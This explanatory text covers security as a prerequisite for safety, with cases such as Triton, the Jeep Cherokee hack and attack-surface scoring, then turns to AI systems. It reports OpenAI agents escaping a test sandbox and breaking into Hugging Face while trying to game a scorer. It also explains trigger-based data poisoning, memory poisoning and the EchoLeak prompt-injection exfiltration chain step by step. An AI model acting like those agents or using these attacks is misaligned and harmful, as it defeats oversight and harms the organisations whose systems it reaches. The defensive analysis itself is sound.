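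One objection to the premise about networks is that safety equipment often sits behind an *air gap*, meaning it has no connection to any other network. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that the air gap is often a myth. The book chapter gives examples from nuclear facilities. In 1992 a contractor doing remote maintenance loaded malware into a plant's control system from his own computer. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, got into a carefully guarded Iranian centrifuge plant, probably on a USB stick that an employee plugged in.

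Stuxnet complicates both sides' arguments, though. It crossed an air gap, but it also shows that distant attackers can sometimes succeed without a network. A network makes attacks easier, lets more people attempt them and, as StJohn-Green notes, lets them do so without putting themselves in danger. An air gap is therefore still worth having, as long as someone regularly checks that the system really is isolated.

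If a safety claim needs a complete security argument, no networked system will ever have a supported safety claim, because no one can show that an attack tree is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues partly concede this. They expect trouble in demonstrating that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test for safety risks. They propose stating which attackers the design is meant to withstand and what resources those attackers have. The argument then depends on these assumptions, but other engineers can challenge them and revise them when attackers improve. StJohn-Green accepts that even this may not be possible for some advanced technology, and thinks engineers should then keep that technology out of systems that matter for safety.

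### The Triton attack

The attack on a Triconex safety system that StJohn-Green recounts tested several of these premises. It happened in 2017 at an oil refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. E&E News, which reconstructed the case in 2019 from interviews and unpublished documents, identified the site as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea. The plant had a *safety instrumented system*, which shuts a process down when a temperature, pressure or other quantity passes a set limit. Schneider Electric made the controllers.

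The intruders got into the company's office computers through a badly configured firewall. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that they were there for at least a year before they reached the safety system. They moved from the office network to the operational technology (the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment), and then to the workstations on which engineers program the safety controllers. They installed malware, now called Triton, on these workstations and disguised it as the manufacturer's program for reading the controllers' logs.

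Triton exploited a flaw in Schneider Electric's controllers that the company did not yet know about. The malware gave the intruders complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). They compromised at least six controllers. They could overwrite a controller only if staff had left it in "program" mode. Engineers set this mode with a physical key and need it only when they are changing the software, so turning the keys back afterwards would have stopped the attack at its last step.

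The plant's staff could first have noticed the attack in June, when a controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller on site and in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems tripped. Engineers in the control room again saw nothing wrong, but this time investigators searched more widely and found strange traffic between the office network and the engineering workstations, and then the malware. People at the refinery had at first mistaken an attack for an accident, the opposite of the mistake Cloudflare's engineers made.

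Bugs in Triton itself exposed the intruders by setting off the controllers' checks. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, who worked for the security company that investigated the attack, write in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the intruders caused the shutdown by accident. E&E News's sources likewise thought the intruders had meant to stay hidden and wait.

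In 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against a programmer at a Russian defence research institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that he and others designed Triton so that the refinery could run unsafely while appearing normal. No court has tested these allegations.

Triton is strong evidence that attackers can remotely take over a plant's last automatic safeguard. According to E&E News, investigators concluded that the intruders had also breached the ordinary control system. The intruders could therefore have created a dangerous condition and disabled the protection against it, like the disgruntled employee at the storage tank.

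The case is weaker evidence about harm, because nobody was hurt. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* draws the opposite lesson, that the safety system noticed an anomaly and "behaved as it was supposed to". That is accurate, and it would have been much worse if the controllers had kept running despite the anomaly. But the controllers were reacting to the intruders' programming mistakes, which better programmers might not have made. The case also cannot show how often such attacks succeed, because owners have publicly reported very few.

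The safe response also stopped production for more than a week, so Triton as it was would have been enough for an attacker who wanted only to shut the refinery down. Netkachova and Bloomfield observe that such fail-safe designs, common in railways and power plants, make denial of service relatively easy.

### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

The refinery was insecure for at least a year, and nobody was harmed. Whether it was unsafe then depends on how one reads the slogan. On an *absolute* reading, an insecure system is always unsafe. On an *evidential* reading, nobody can show that an insecure system is safe, even if it is. On a *graded* reading, a system is unsafe to the extent that an attacker can bring it into a hazardous state.

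People easily confuse these readings. The NPSA borrows a sentence from Netkachova and Bloomfield, that a safety case is "incomplete and unconvincing without a consideration of the impact of security", and then restates it with "in other words" as "if it's not secure, it's not safe". The two claims differ because a safety case can consider security thoroughly and conclude that a completely unprotected device is harmless.

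A furnace controller in a locked room, with no password and no connection to anything, is unsafe on the absolute reading because anybody at the keyboard can change the temperature limit. That seems wrong if only two reliable people have a key. A defender of the absolute reading can reply that the lock is a security measure, so the controller is secure, but that makes the slogan a much weaker claim than it seemed. The evidential reading works better. It requires the owner to explain who holds the keys, how software updates get into the room and whether anyone charges a phone from the controller's USB port. That explanation might take a page. On the graded reading, some danger remains, mostly from the two people with keys and whatever they carry in.

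A mechanical relief valve is a harder case for the absolute reading. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure in a vessel exceeds a limit and pushes it open. The valve has no software, so nobody can hack it over a network, although a saboteur with a spanner could screw it down. Jeffries and colleagues recommend such valves, and safety logic built from electrical relays, as protection against attacks like Triton. If intruders can easily get into the vessel's electronic controller, but the valve can release pressure faster than they can build it up, the system is insecure but still safe from bursting.

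Even so, somebody has to check the "if". Suppose that engineers chose the valve on the assumption that only one of three pumps would ever run at a time. An intruder who controls the pumps can run all three, and the valve may be too small. The evidential reading would bring this out, because it makes the engineers work out the worst that an attacker could command. (The valve also does nothing about hazards other than pressure.)

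The last case is a system that nobody has any reason to attack, such as a village swimming pool whose chlorine pump anyone can operate over the internet with the factory password. The graded reading may exaggerate the danger here, because a stranger could easily poison the swimmers but might never try. The risk depends on an attacker's motive as well as his ability. Motive is the hardest part to estimate, however, and criminals who scan the internet for factory passwords could find the pump without looking for it specifically. Under the evidential reading, "nobody would bother" is an assumption that the owner cannot check and that can suddenly become false, so it gives a safety case very little support.

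The absolute reading is therefore false. The argument from premises supports the evidential reading instead, and that reading is useful for deciding what a safety case must contain. An owner can't use it to decide how much to spend, because the furnace and the pool both need a security argument but only one of them urgently needs a new password. The graded reading is better for that decision, provided it takes some account of who is likely to attack.

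### What the safety standards require

Two international standards show how far engineers have made the evidential reading a requirement. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in electrical and electronic systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries.

Clause 7.4.2.3 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to identify hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorised action. If they find that such action is a foreseeable security threat, they "should" analyse the threats. Under clause 7.5.2.2, they should then analyse the system's vulnerabilities to specify security requirements. Both analyses are recommendations, because standards use "shall" for requirements. The standard does not cover security measures and refers readers to the IEC 62443 series for guidance.

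The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 is firmer, since clause 8.2.4 uses "shall" to require a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. The assessment must cover the threats, their likelihood and consequences, and every phase from design to maintenance. Clause 11.2.12 requires a design that can withstand the risks identified. Clause 11.7.3.2 requires access protection for the functions that change the system's program or operating mode, and is meant to prevent lapses such as leaving a Triconex key in "program".

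The book chapter on the two standards argues that these clauses would not eliminate the weaknesses that the think tank Chatham House found at nuclear plants in 2015, such as unchanged factory passwords. IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve security, and IEC 61511 requires access control but gives no guidance on who should have access. This criticism is a little harsh, because a standard that listed every careless practice would soon be out of date. StJohn-Green makes the more serious criticism that IEC 61511 doesn't specify when to repeat the security assessment, although the risk can change in a day.

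Vague security requirements can also lead companies to buy the cheapest product that appears to meet them. *Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (Oliveira, 2024) describes a company that builds a control system as usual, then adds the cheapest certified firewall when told the system must be secure. If nobody configures the firewall properly or keeps it up to date, it may be what Oliveira calls a "ghost barrier". Petro Rabigh also had a firewall. StJohn-Green calls such an outer layer seductive but unrealistic, because engineers also need to detect intruders who get through it and recover from them, which requires changes inside the system.

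The clauses are still current. The IEC (2026) sells the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 with a 2017 amendment. The 61508 Association expects a third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

### Secure and still dangerous

Joe Weiss, a nuclear engineer who writes about control systems, thinks enthusiasm for security has gone too far. In Control Global's *Secure-by-design is not the same as safe-by-design* (2024), he describes an iPhone app that controlled insulin pumps over Bluetooth. The manufacturer had done cybersecurity testing. But the app kept crashing, the phone kept restarting it, and the repeated communication drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By April 2024 there were 224 reports of injuries.

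Another of his cases is a pump that assists the heart. If the pump was running when someone reconnected it to a controller, it could stop, because an old stop command was still in a queue. No alarm warned the user.

No attacker was involved in either case, and better passwords would not have helped. Weiss blames inadequate safety engineering, especially a failure to foresee how the parts of a system would interact. He shows that security is not sufficient for safety, which is consistent with the slogan's claim that it is necessary. His concern is how manufacturers divide their attention. If a manufacturer spends most of a fixed testing budget on testing against attacks, patients may be worse off.

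Weiss also writes that control system "cyber incidents" have harmed and killed thousands of people. He counts accidents as well as attacks, including any failure of electronic communication that affects safety, so his figure is not for hacking alone. If anything, it suggests that much harm would remain even if systems were well defended against intruders.

### What an AI safety test describes

Developers support many of their safety claims about an AI model by testing it. Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer its staff's questions about drug doses. The developer sends the model 10,000 difficult questions and counts the dangerous answers. The result describes one particular combination of the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), the standing instructions that the hospital places before every question, and the monitoring software that checks each answer before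 anyone sees it.

The result applies to the model that doctors use only if the deployed system is equivalent to the evaluated one, which is the same claim made in the infusion pump's safety case. An intruder could make that claim false by replacing the weights with a version that gives wrong doses for one drug, or by deleting the instruction never to suggest more than the maximum dose. He could also switch off the monitoring, in which case the model would behave as it did in the tests but nothing would stop its occasional bad answer. In each case the developer's report would still be accurate about the system that was tested, but it would no longer describe the one the hospital is using.

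So the test results are valid only if nobody has altered these parts. But the results can mislead even if the parts are unaltered. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) describes *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. The attacker can make the bad behaviour depend on a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. If the poisoning happens before the tests and the testers never type the phrase, they will miss the behaviour. The hospital then receives exactly the model that the developer tested, so comparing the two sets of weights will show no difference.

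The other reason is that an attacker chooses the inputs. If the model gave one dangerous answer to the 10,000 questions, and the staff ask similar questions, they can expect about one dangerous answer in every 10,000. An attacker who finds the question that produced it can ask it every time. Heiser makes the same point about software faults. It is only slightly weaker for a language model, whose answers vary, because an attacker who succeeds on one attempt in five can ask five or ten times.

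### Whether AI security must come first

Tallam concludes from such dangers that security is a "non-negotiable prerequisite" for using AI where much is at stake. On this view, organisations first protect their data, models and computing systems, then add safety measures such as transparent decisions and rules for accountability, and then keep improving both.

This argument is partly well founded, because safety measures can depend on security. For example, an organisation relies on logs to know what its model did, and if intruders can edit those logs, it may be falsely reassured. However, the paper is an argument and a survey of other people's work, and it includes no experiment comparing security-first projects with others. Tallam is affiliated with the University of California, Berkeley, and with Sentinel.AI, a security company. The company has an interest in the answer, though that is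 no reason to reject the argument.

Safety's dependence on security does not mean that security must come first. Builders can finish a house's foundations before building on them, but nobody finishes securing an AI system, as Tallam agrees in calling for continuous reassessment. If safety work had to wait until the system was secure, it would never begin. The paper also describes security and safety as "fundamentally interdependent", which is hard to reconcile with treating one as the foundation of the other. Security also depends on safety. An AI agent that breaks into computers during a routine task, as OpenAI's did with the Medicare portal, is a security problem because of how it behaves.

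Weiss's objection also applies here. The triage model that meets its specification but underrates one group of patients would still do so if its security were perfect, because security protects a system as it is, including its faults.

The engineers who developed security-informed safety work in a different order. The first of the eight steps in Bloomfield and colleagues' risk assessment is to describe the system and gather any existing safety cases. The engineers then identify threats, and later work out specific attacks, concentrating on those with large consequences. IEC 61508 likewise starts with the hazards and recommends a threat analysis if the hazards warrant one. This order is practical because the hospital's security staff cannot protect everything equally well. Until somebody has worked out that a missing line about maximum doses could kill a patient, they have no particular reason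 to guard that line more closely than any other text.

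## What an attack surface is and what a network connection adds

To guard the line about maximum doses, the hospital's security staff must know how an outsider could reach it. Security engineers begin by mapping the *attack surface*, which is all the points and channels through which an outsider can send something into a system or take something out. *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter, uses its author's iPhone as an example. A thief could steal the phone or tamper with a charging station. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network could intercept its data, and someone on another continent could send it a malicious link. Every app adds more ways in, even if its programmers have made no mistakes.

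Attack surface, vulnerability, threat and risk are different things. Suppose the owner of the furnace in the locked room adds a web page so that an engineer can change the temperature from home. The page is part of the *attack surface*. If its log-in form crashes the controller when somebody enters a very long password, that is a *vulnerability*. A criminal who scans the internet for such pages is a *threat*, a person or event that could do damage through a vulnerability. The *risk* depends on how likely he is to succeed, what is in the furnace and who is near it.

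The owner has more control over the attack surface than over the other three. She can take the page down at any time, but she can repair only the vulnerabilities she knows about, and she has no influence over the criminal.

### Measuring a surface without counting bugs

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing the security of two versions of the same system by counting the opportunities for attack in each. They reason that a more exposed version gives attackers more to try and is therefore a more likely target. Counting the bugs people have found is a common way to judge a program's security, but it can mislead because a program with no reported bugs may be one that nobody has examined.

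Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later developed a measure based on what goes into and out of a program. An *entry point* is a routine that receives data from outside, and an *exit point* is a routine that sends data out. A *channel* is the connection an outsider uses to reach these routines, such as a network port. An *untrusted data item* is stored data, such as a file, that an outsider can alter before the program reads it or read after the program writes it.

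A routine that runs with an administrator's privileges is more useful to an attacker than one that can do very little, and a routine open to everybody is more useful than one behind a password. Manadhata and Wing therefore weight each item:

contribution = damage potential / effort

They estimate a routine's damage potential from the privileges it runs with, and the effort needed to attack through it from the access rights an attacker must first obtain. They then add up the contributions to get separate totals for methods (the entry and exit points), channels and data.

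The invented scores below, from 1 to 5, compare the furnace program before and after it gets its web page. An effort score of 5 means an attacker must get into the locked room, 3 means they must obtain a password, and 1 means anyone can carry out the attack.

| Item | Type | Damage | Effort | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine that reads the keypad | method | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Routine that shows the temperature | method | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
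| USB port | channel | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Settings file | data | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| *Added:* log-in routine | method | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| *Added:* remote temperature control | method | 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| *Added:* remote temperature display | method | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| *Added:* network port | channel | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| *Added:* cookie in the visitor's browser | data | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

The total rises from 1.2 to 8.2 for methods, from 1 to 4 for channels and from 1 to 3 for data, although nobody has found a bug in either version.

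The log-in routine, which the owner added as a protection, makes the largest contribution. It has to process whatever a stranger types before that person has proved who they are, and in this program it runs with full control of the furnace. If the programmers moved it into a separate process that could only check passwords, its damage score might fall to 1 and the total for methods to 4.2, and the engineer at home would notice no difference.

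Someone has to choose the scores, and it is not obvious whether an administrator's privileges should score five times as high as a guest's or fifty times. The measure is more trustworthy for comparing two versions of one program than for comparing a furnace's software with a bank's.

### What a connection changes

The network connection mainly affects the table's effort column, by making attacks easier. Two people have keys to the furnace room, but billions of people can reach a public web page, as can the automated programs they run. Someone who has learned to break into one web page can also try the same method on every similar page, without the travel a burglar needs to get from one furnace room to the next.

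A connection also lets an intruder reach one part of a system through another. If 20 devices share a network on which each can contact all the others, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs of devices, and an intruder who controls one device can try to attack the other 19 from it. These internal routes are easy to miss when engineers measure a whole network from outside. For example, a routine that accepts data only from a neighboring device becomes an entry point once an outsider takes over that device. Engineers can remove some of these routes, for instance by using links that carry data in only one direction.

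Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, apply similar reasoning to AI. A deployed model is one component among sensors, databases and other software. Researchers have worked extensively on fooling models mathematically. In a well-known example, they altered a photograph of a school bus with noise too faint for a person to see, and the model labelled it an ostrich. Smith and Ingram point out that ordinary hacking, such as editing the file that stores the model's answers, is often more practical for an attacker who already has access to the computers.

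### The Jeep Cherokee

Cars had internal networks long before anyone could reach them from the internet. From 2010, researchers showed that they could inject messages into a car's CAN bus, the network that links its electronic parts, and so affect its physical systems. Critics objected that an attacker would have to get close to the car first, as Valasek and Miller (2015) recall in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. The two had taken over a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius in 2013, but, according to Fortune (2015), with computers plugged into the dashboard. (A person sitting in the car can do plenty of damage without a computer.)

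The 2014 Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system, Uconnect, had a cellular connection. According to eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely*, a simple scan found that a service meant for messages between programs inside the system was open to the outside and did not require callers to prove who they were. Researchers used the entertainment system to reach other parts of the car. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes a test drive for the magazine Wired in which they cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

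The type of connection determined how close an attacker had to be. *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), explains that attacks through the car's Wi-Fi worked only within about 100 feet. Over the cellular network, the attacker could be on the other side of the country. The researchers estimated that as many as 471,000 vehicles on the road were exposed, and the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million.

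The brakes responded to messages on the internal network, which was a reasonable design while only the car's own parts could send them. Once the entertainment system had a cellular connection, a safety analysis of the brakes had to include that system too, even though the brakes were no less reliable than before.

The Jeep case is strong evidence that a safe machine can become unsafe through a connection added for another purpose. It does not show how many people would attack cars, because the attackers were researchers. According to IC3, the study also took them several months, which is longer than most criminals would spend on one model of car.

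### Why cheap attempts matter

An attacker's limited patience used to be part of a system's protection. Skilled people get tired, and they move on to easier targets. If software makes the attempts, even very poor odds can add up. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is one in 10,000, then 100 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing at least one success, around 6,900 attempts have a 50% chance, and 17,600 attempts have about an 83% chance. To bring the chance for 17,600 attempts down to 1%, the owner would have to reduce *p* to about one in 1.75 million.

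Patience helps an attacker even more when an intrusion needs several steps. Suppose there are three, and an attempt at each succeeds one time in 100. If any failure sent the attacker back to the beginning, he would need a million runs on average. An attacker who keeps his progress needs only about 300 attempts, 100 for each step. Layers of defence multiply the difficulty of an intrusion only if defenders remove the intruder between attempts, which is a good reason to spend money on detecting intruders.

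Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of success. A thousand attempts with a password that the owner has already changed will all fail. Suppose that half of all systems have no weakness the attacker can use, while in the other half each attempt succeeds two times in 10,000. A single attempt on a system picked at random still has a one in 10,000 chance. But 17,600 attempts on that system have only about a 49% chance, because half of systems have no weakness to exploit, however many times the attacker tries. Repeated failures can also alert the defenders. But attackers learn from failures, so their thousandth attempt may be much better than their first.

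### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The figure of 17,600 comes from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but could not yet identify the model behind it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring the hacking abilities of two models and had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents got out of their isolated test environment. OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended byproduct of attempts to solve the test. Earlier in July, agents had also compromised one of OpenAI's internal services, causing an outage.

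Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack. Its summary, which Schneier reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly one every 22 seconds for four and a half days.

The agents got in through the software that processes datasets. Strangers can upload datasets to Hugging Face, so this software routinely handles untrusted files. A malicious dataset made it run the agents' code. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. As in the Jeep, a part that had to be exposed to the outside gave access to internal parts.

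The harm was small for an intrusion of this size. The agents opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed connected to the test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. The company still had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace the stolen credentials.

METR, which sent investigators to OpenAI's offices, found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR's data missed a small fraction of the activity,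 and the rest was so extensive that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

The agents' attempts were far from independent. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The next day it found a way to make Hugging Face's server leak data through an uploaded dataset. Another agent reproduced the method, and hundreds abandoned what they were doing to build on it. Many of the 17,600 actions also came after the agents were inside. The 83% therefore illustrates the effect persistence can have and is not an estimate of Hugging Face's chances.

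The weaknesses were mostly familiar. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, writes that most of the attempts went nowhere, but the agents kept switching routes and returning to old leads until they found enough ordinary weaknesses that worked in combination. The weaknesses he lists from this and other recent incidents are accounts with too much access, internal systems exposed for no good reason, and everyday configuration mistakes. In a blog post on the timeline, Willison (2026) quotes the lesson Hugging Face drew, that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

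Willison goes further and concludes that the best models, without guardrails, will find an exploit if one exists. METR's findings give some reason to doubt this. During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the test's scorer. They had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but didn't use them because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the codes would have worked. More than a thousand agents had spent days looking for a way around a check that did not exist. It is slightly reassuring that persistent agents can miss an exploit that would work, but Hugging Face could not have safely relied on that.

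*Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. Many of the newly reported cases involved only public databases and websites. In one case, an agent looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and began testing for security flaws. Jack Cable, who co-wrote a report on such incidents, told Sabin that the hacks were "quite rudimentary" and that defenders had known for decades how to prevent most of them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) says that many flaws in AI agents themselves also belong to classes that engineers have long seen in other software.

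Old defences therefore still work. When an owner cancels a leaked password, every attempt that depended on it fails, however many there are. But speed matters more than it used to. Lorica notes that Hugging Face's security systems picked up warning signs but people were slow to act on them. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes, on any day of the week.

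### When a larger surface is not a weaker one

A larger attack surface makes a system weaker if everything else is equal, but it seldom is. A bank's website may have hundreds of pages and a team that monitors them day and night, while the chlorine pump at a village swimming pool has a single web page and a factory password. The pump is much easier to break into, even though its attack surface is far smaller.

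Some additions to the attack surface also make a system safer. A channel for software updates is one of the most dangerous entry points, because whoever controls it can replace the program. But without one, the manufacturer has to repair its products one at a time. A recall depends on 1.4 million owners acting, while a carmaker that can send updates by radio might fix most of the cars within days. Monitoring software also adds to the attack surface, because it has to read data that attackers can influence, but Hugging Face first detected its intruders with such software.

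Adding up contributions can also hide the one item that matters. On the furnace's scale, a museum website with 40 public pages that only display text scores 40, one for each page. A floodgate controller that accepts a single command from anybody scores 5. By this measure the museum is eight times as exposed, even though only the floodgate could drown people downstream. An engineer can correct the mistake by stretching the damage scale or by examining the worst item separately, but either way she has to find out what the command would do to the river, which a list of network ports doesn't show.

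## How AI components widen the attack surface

A list of network ports describes a system's attack surface even less completely when the program behind a port is a language model. An outsider has to find a mistake in an ordinary mail program's code to take it over, but can influence a model that reads mail by sending an email. Engineers also tend to add such models to systems that already have weaknesses, so the model enlarges an attack surface that already includes those weaknesses.

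### Instructions and data in one stream

A mail program treats a message as data, so if the message contains the words "delete all files", the program displays them. Conventional software sometimes confuses data with instructions, but this is a programming mistake with a known fix. In *SQL injection*, for example, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs part of that text. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately.

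A language model receives commands and data through the same channel. The software around it joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents it has found into one text, which the model continues according to patterns it learned in training. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of the text, but training doesn't guarantee that it always will. Input is also harder to check than in a date field, which can reject anything that isn't a date. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that ordinary language has no fixed structure to check.

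Prompt injection exploits this mixture. In a *direct* injection, the attacker types text into the model. In an *indirect* one, the attacker puts the text in an email, web page or file that someone else's model later reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. When the goal was to make the agent do something forbidden, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones.

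The triage model in the hypothetical hospital reads only numbers, so an intruder can feed it false numbers but cannot give it instructions. If the hospital replaced it with a language model that also read referral letters, anyone who could get a letter into the file could try to move a patient up or down the list.

### Tools and delegated permissions

A chatbot that follows an injected instruction gives a bad answer, which a sensible reader may ignore. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that the same attack can make an agent with tools run code, send out data or do something irreversible. The agent acts under its user's log-in, so a file server receives what looks like a normal request from an employee.

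Some Unix programs run with the administrator's rights no matter who starts them. This lets users, for instance, change their own passwords in a file that only the administrator may edit, but anyone who can trick such a program can use its rights. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) compares a misled language model to this kind of program. However, the password program does one job and its programmers can check the few inputs it accepts, whereas an agent with access to a mailbox, a calendar and a file store will attempt almost any task that someone can describe in words.

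### Training data and model files

Tampering with a product before delivery is an old supply-chain risk, but it is harder to detect in an AI model than in conventional software. An investigator who has the software's source code can compare it with an earlier version and read the lines that changed. A model file holds billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them that the model will misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. Comparing two versions doesn't help much, because even legitimate retraining changes numbers throughout the file.

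Some of the training data also comes from strangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 lists public web pages, which the company collects with a crawler, among the model's training sources. Anthropic filters this material and removes duplicates, and one hostile page has little weight among billions of ordinary ones. However, an attacker who wants the model to misbehave only after an unusual phrase doesn't have to outweigh the ordinary pages, since hardly any of them contain the phrase.

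The hospital could not tell from a valid digital signature on the model file whether someone had poisoned the training data before the developer signed the file. The hospital can create the same problem by retraining its triage model every month on recent cases, because anyone who can edit the patient records can then influence next month's model.

### Stored memory

A hostile message affects a model without memory only while the message is in the model's input, but many assistants now keep notes between sessions. Suppose an office assistant summarises an email falsely claiming that a supplier has changed banks, and saves the new account number as a fact. The employee deletes the email, but three weeks later she asks the assistant to prepare a payment, and it uses the false number. In the taxonomy's terms, the note is a dormant fault, and someone who investigates only the payment session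 will find nothing hostile in it.

Ghosh and colleagues list memory poisoning among the security failures that lead to safety harms, because the agent bases later decisions on a false history. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted it among four ways that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

Databases can keep false entries too, but an accounts database stores a supplier's bank details in their own field, and programmers can allow only two people to change it. An AI assistant's memory is often free text. The assistant needs permission to write there, and any message it reads may lead it to save a note. A note can contain an instruction as easily as a fact. Restarting the assistant won't remove a harmful note, so the owner has to find it or wipe the whole memory, including the useful notes.

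### Cameras, microphones and other sensors

A person can fool a thermostat by holding a lighter under it, but this changes only the temperature it reports. A camera connected to a model that can read takes in every sign, label and sheet of paper in view, and a microphone picks up the television as well as the user. An attacker can therefore try to give a robot instructions by leaving a printed notice where it will pass, even if the robot has no network connection.

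Most of the evidence so far concerns image files and screenshots. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which researchers hid small or low-contrast instructions in medical images, and other instructions that appeared only when software shrank a picture. A doctor might see nothing odd in such an image. Printed notices are harder to design because they have to work in changing light and from different angles, so success with image files doesn't show how often a printed notice would work on a real robot.

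### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats and giving a language model whatever looks relevant. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could use it to steal an organisation's data by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. The two companies disclosed it on 11 June.

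The email first had to pass a filter that looked for prompt injections. The researchers phrased their instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the filter let the message through. Copilot also had to retrieve the email, but the researchers couldn't know what the employee would ask. They therefore made the email long and repeated the instructions under headings on many office topics, so that some part of it would match many different questions.

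An attacker can email an employee instructions written for Copilot. Even if the employee never opens the email, Copilot may retrieve it along with the project files when the employee asks about a project. The model reads the email and the files as one text. If it follows the email's instructions, it picks out the most sensitive information it has retrieved and writes it into the web address of an image on the attacker's server. Any request for that address sends the information to the attacker.

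Copilot was supposed to remove outside links from its answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them, and the researchers used a less common one. Since browsers load images automatically, the employee didn't have to click anything. The last safeguard was a list of sites from which the browser could load images on Copilot's page. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and it would fetch any address it was given, including the attacker's. The email also contained an instruction not to cite it, so the employee would have seen an answer and perhaps a broken image.

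The theft required every one of these steps to work, so Microsoft could have stopped it at any of them. But the filter and the model both had to detect hostile wording, and an attacker can reword an email as often as he likes. The browser's list didn't depend on wording, so it was the defence that most needed to work. It failed because a trusted service forwarded requests to anyone, which is an ordinary weakness. Reddy and Gujral also expect a strict list to block the final step, though they worked from public reports and ran no experiments. A sound list would have stopped the secrets from leaking, but it would not have stopped the email from making Copilot give a false answer.

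The attack breached confidentiality. It also compromised the integrity of Copilot's answers, because an outsider secretly shaped one of them, although he altered no files. Like the hospital's triage model, Copilot stayed online but delivered incorrect service, so in the strict sense it was neither reliable nor available. Nobody would have been physically injured unless the stolen file contained something like the address of a person in hiding.

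This was a demonstration, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft still rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5. Ravia, whose team discovered EchoLeak, writes that as far as they know, customers could not have prevented it through any setting or behaviour. His employer sells protection against such attacks, but the claim is plausible because every safeguard that failed was Microsoft's, so companies using Copilot had to rely on Microsoft.

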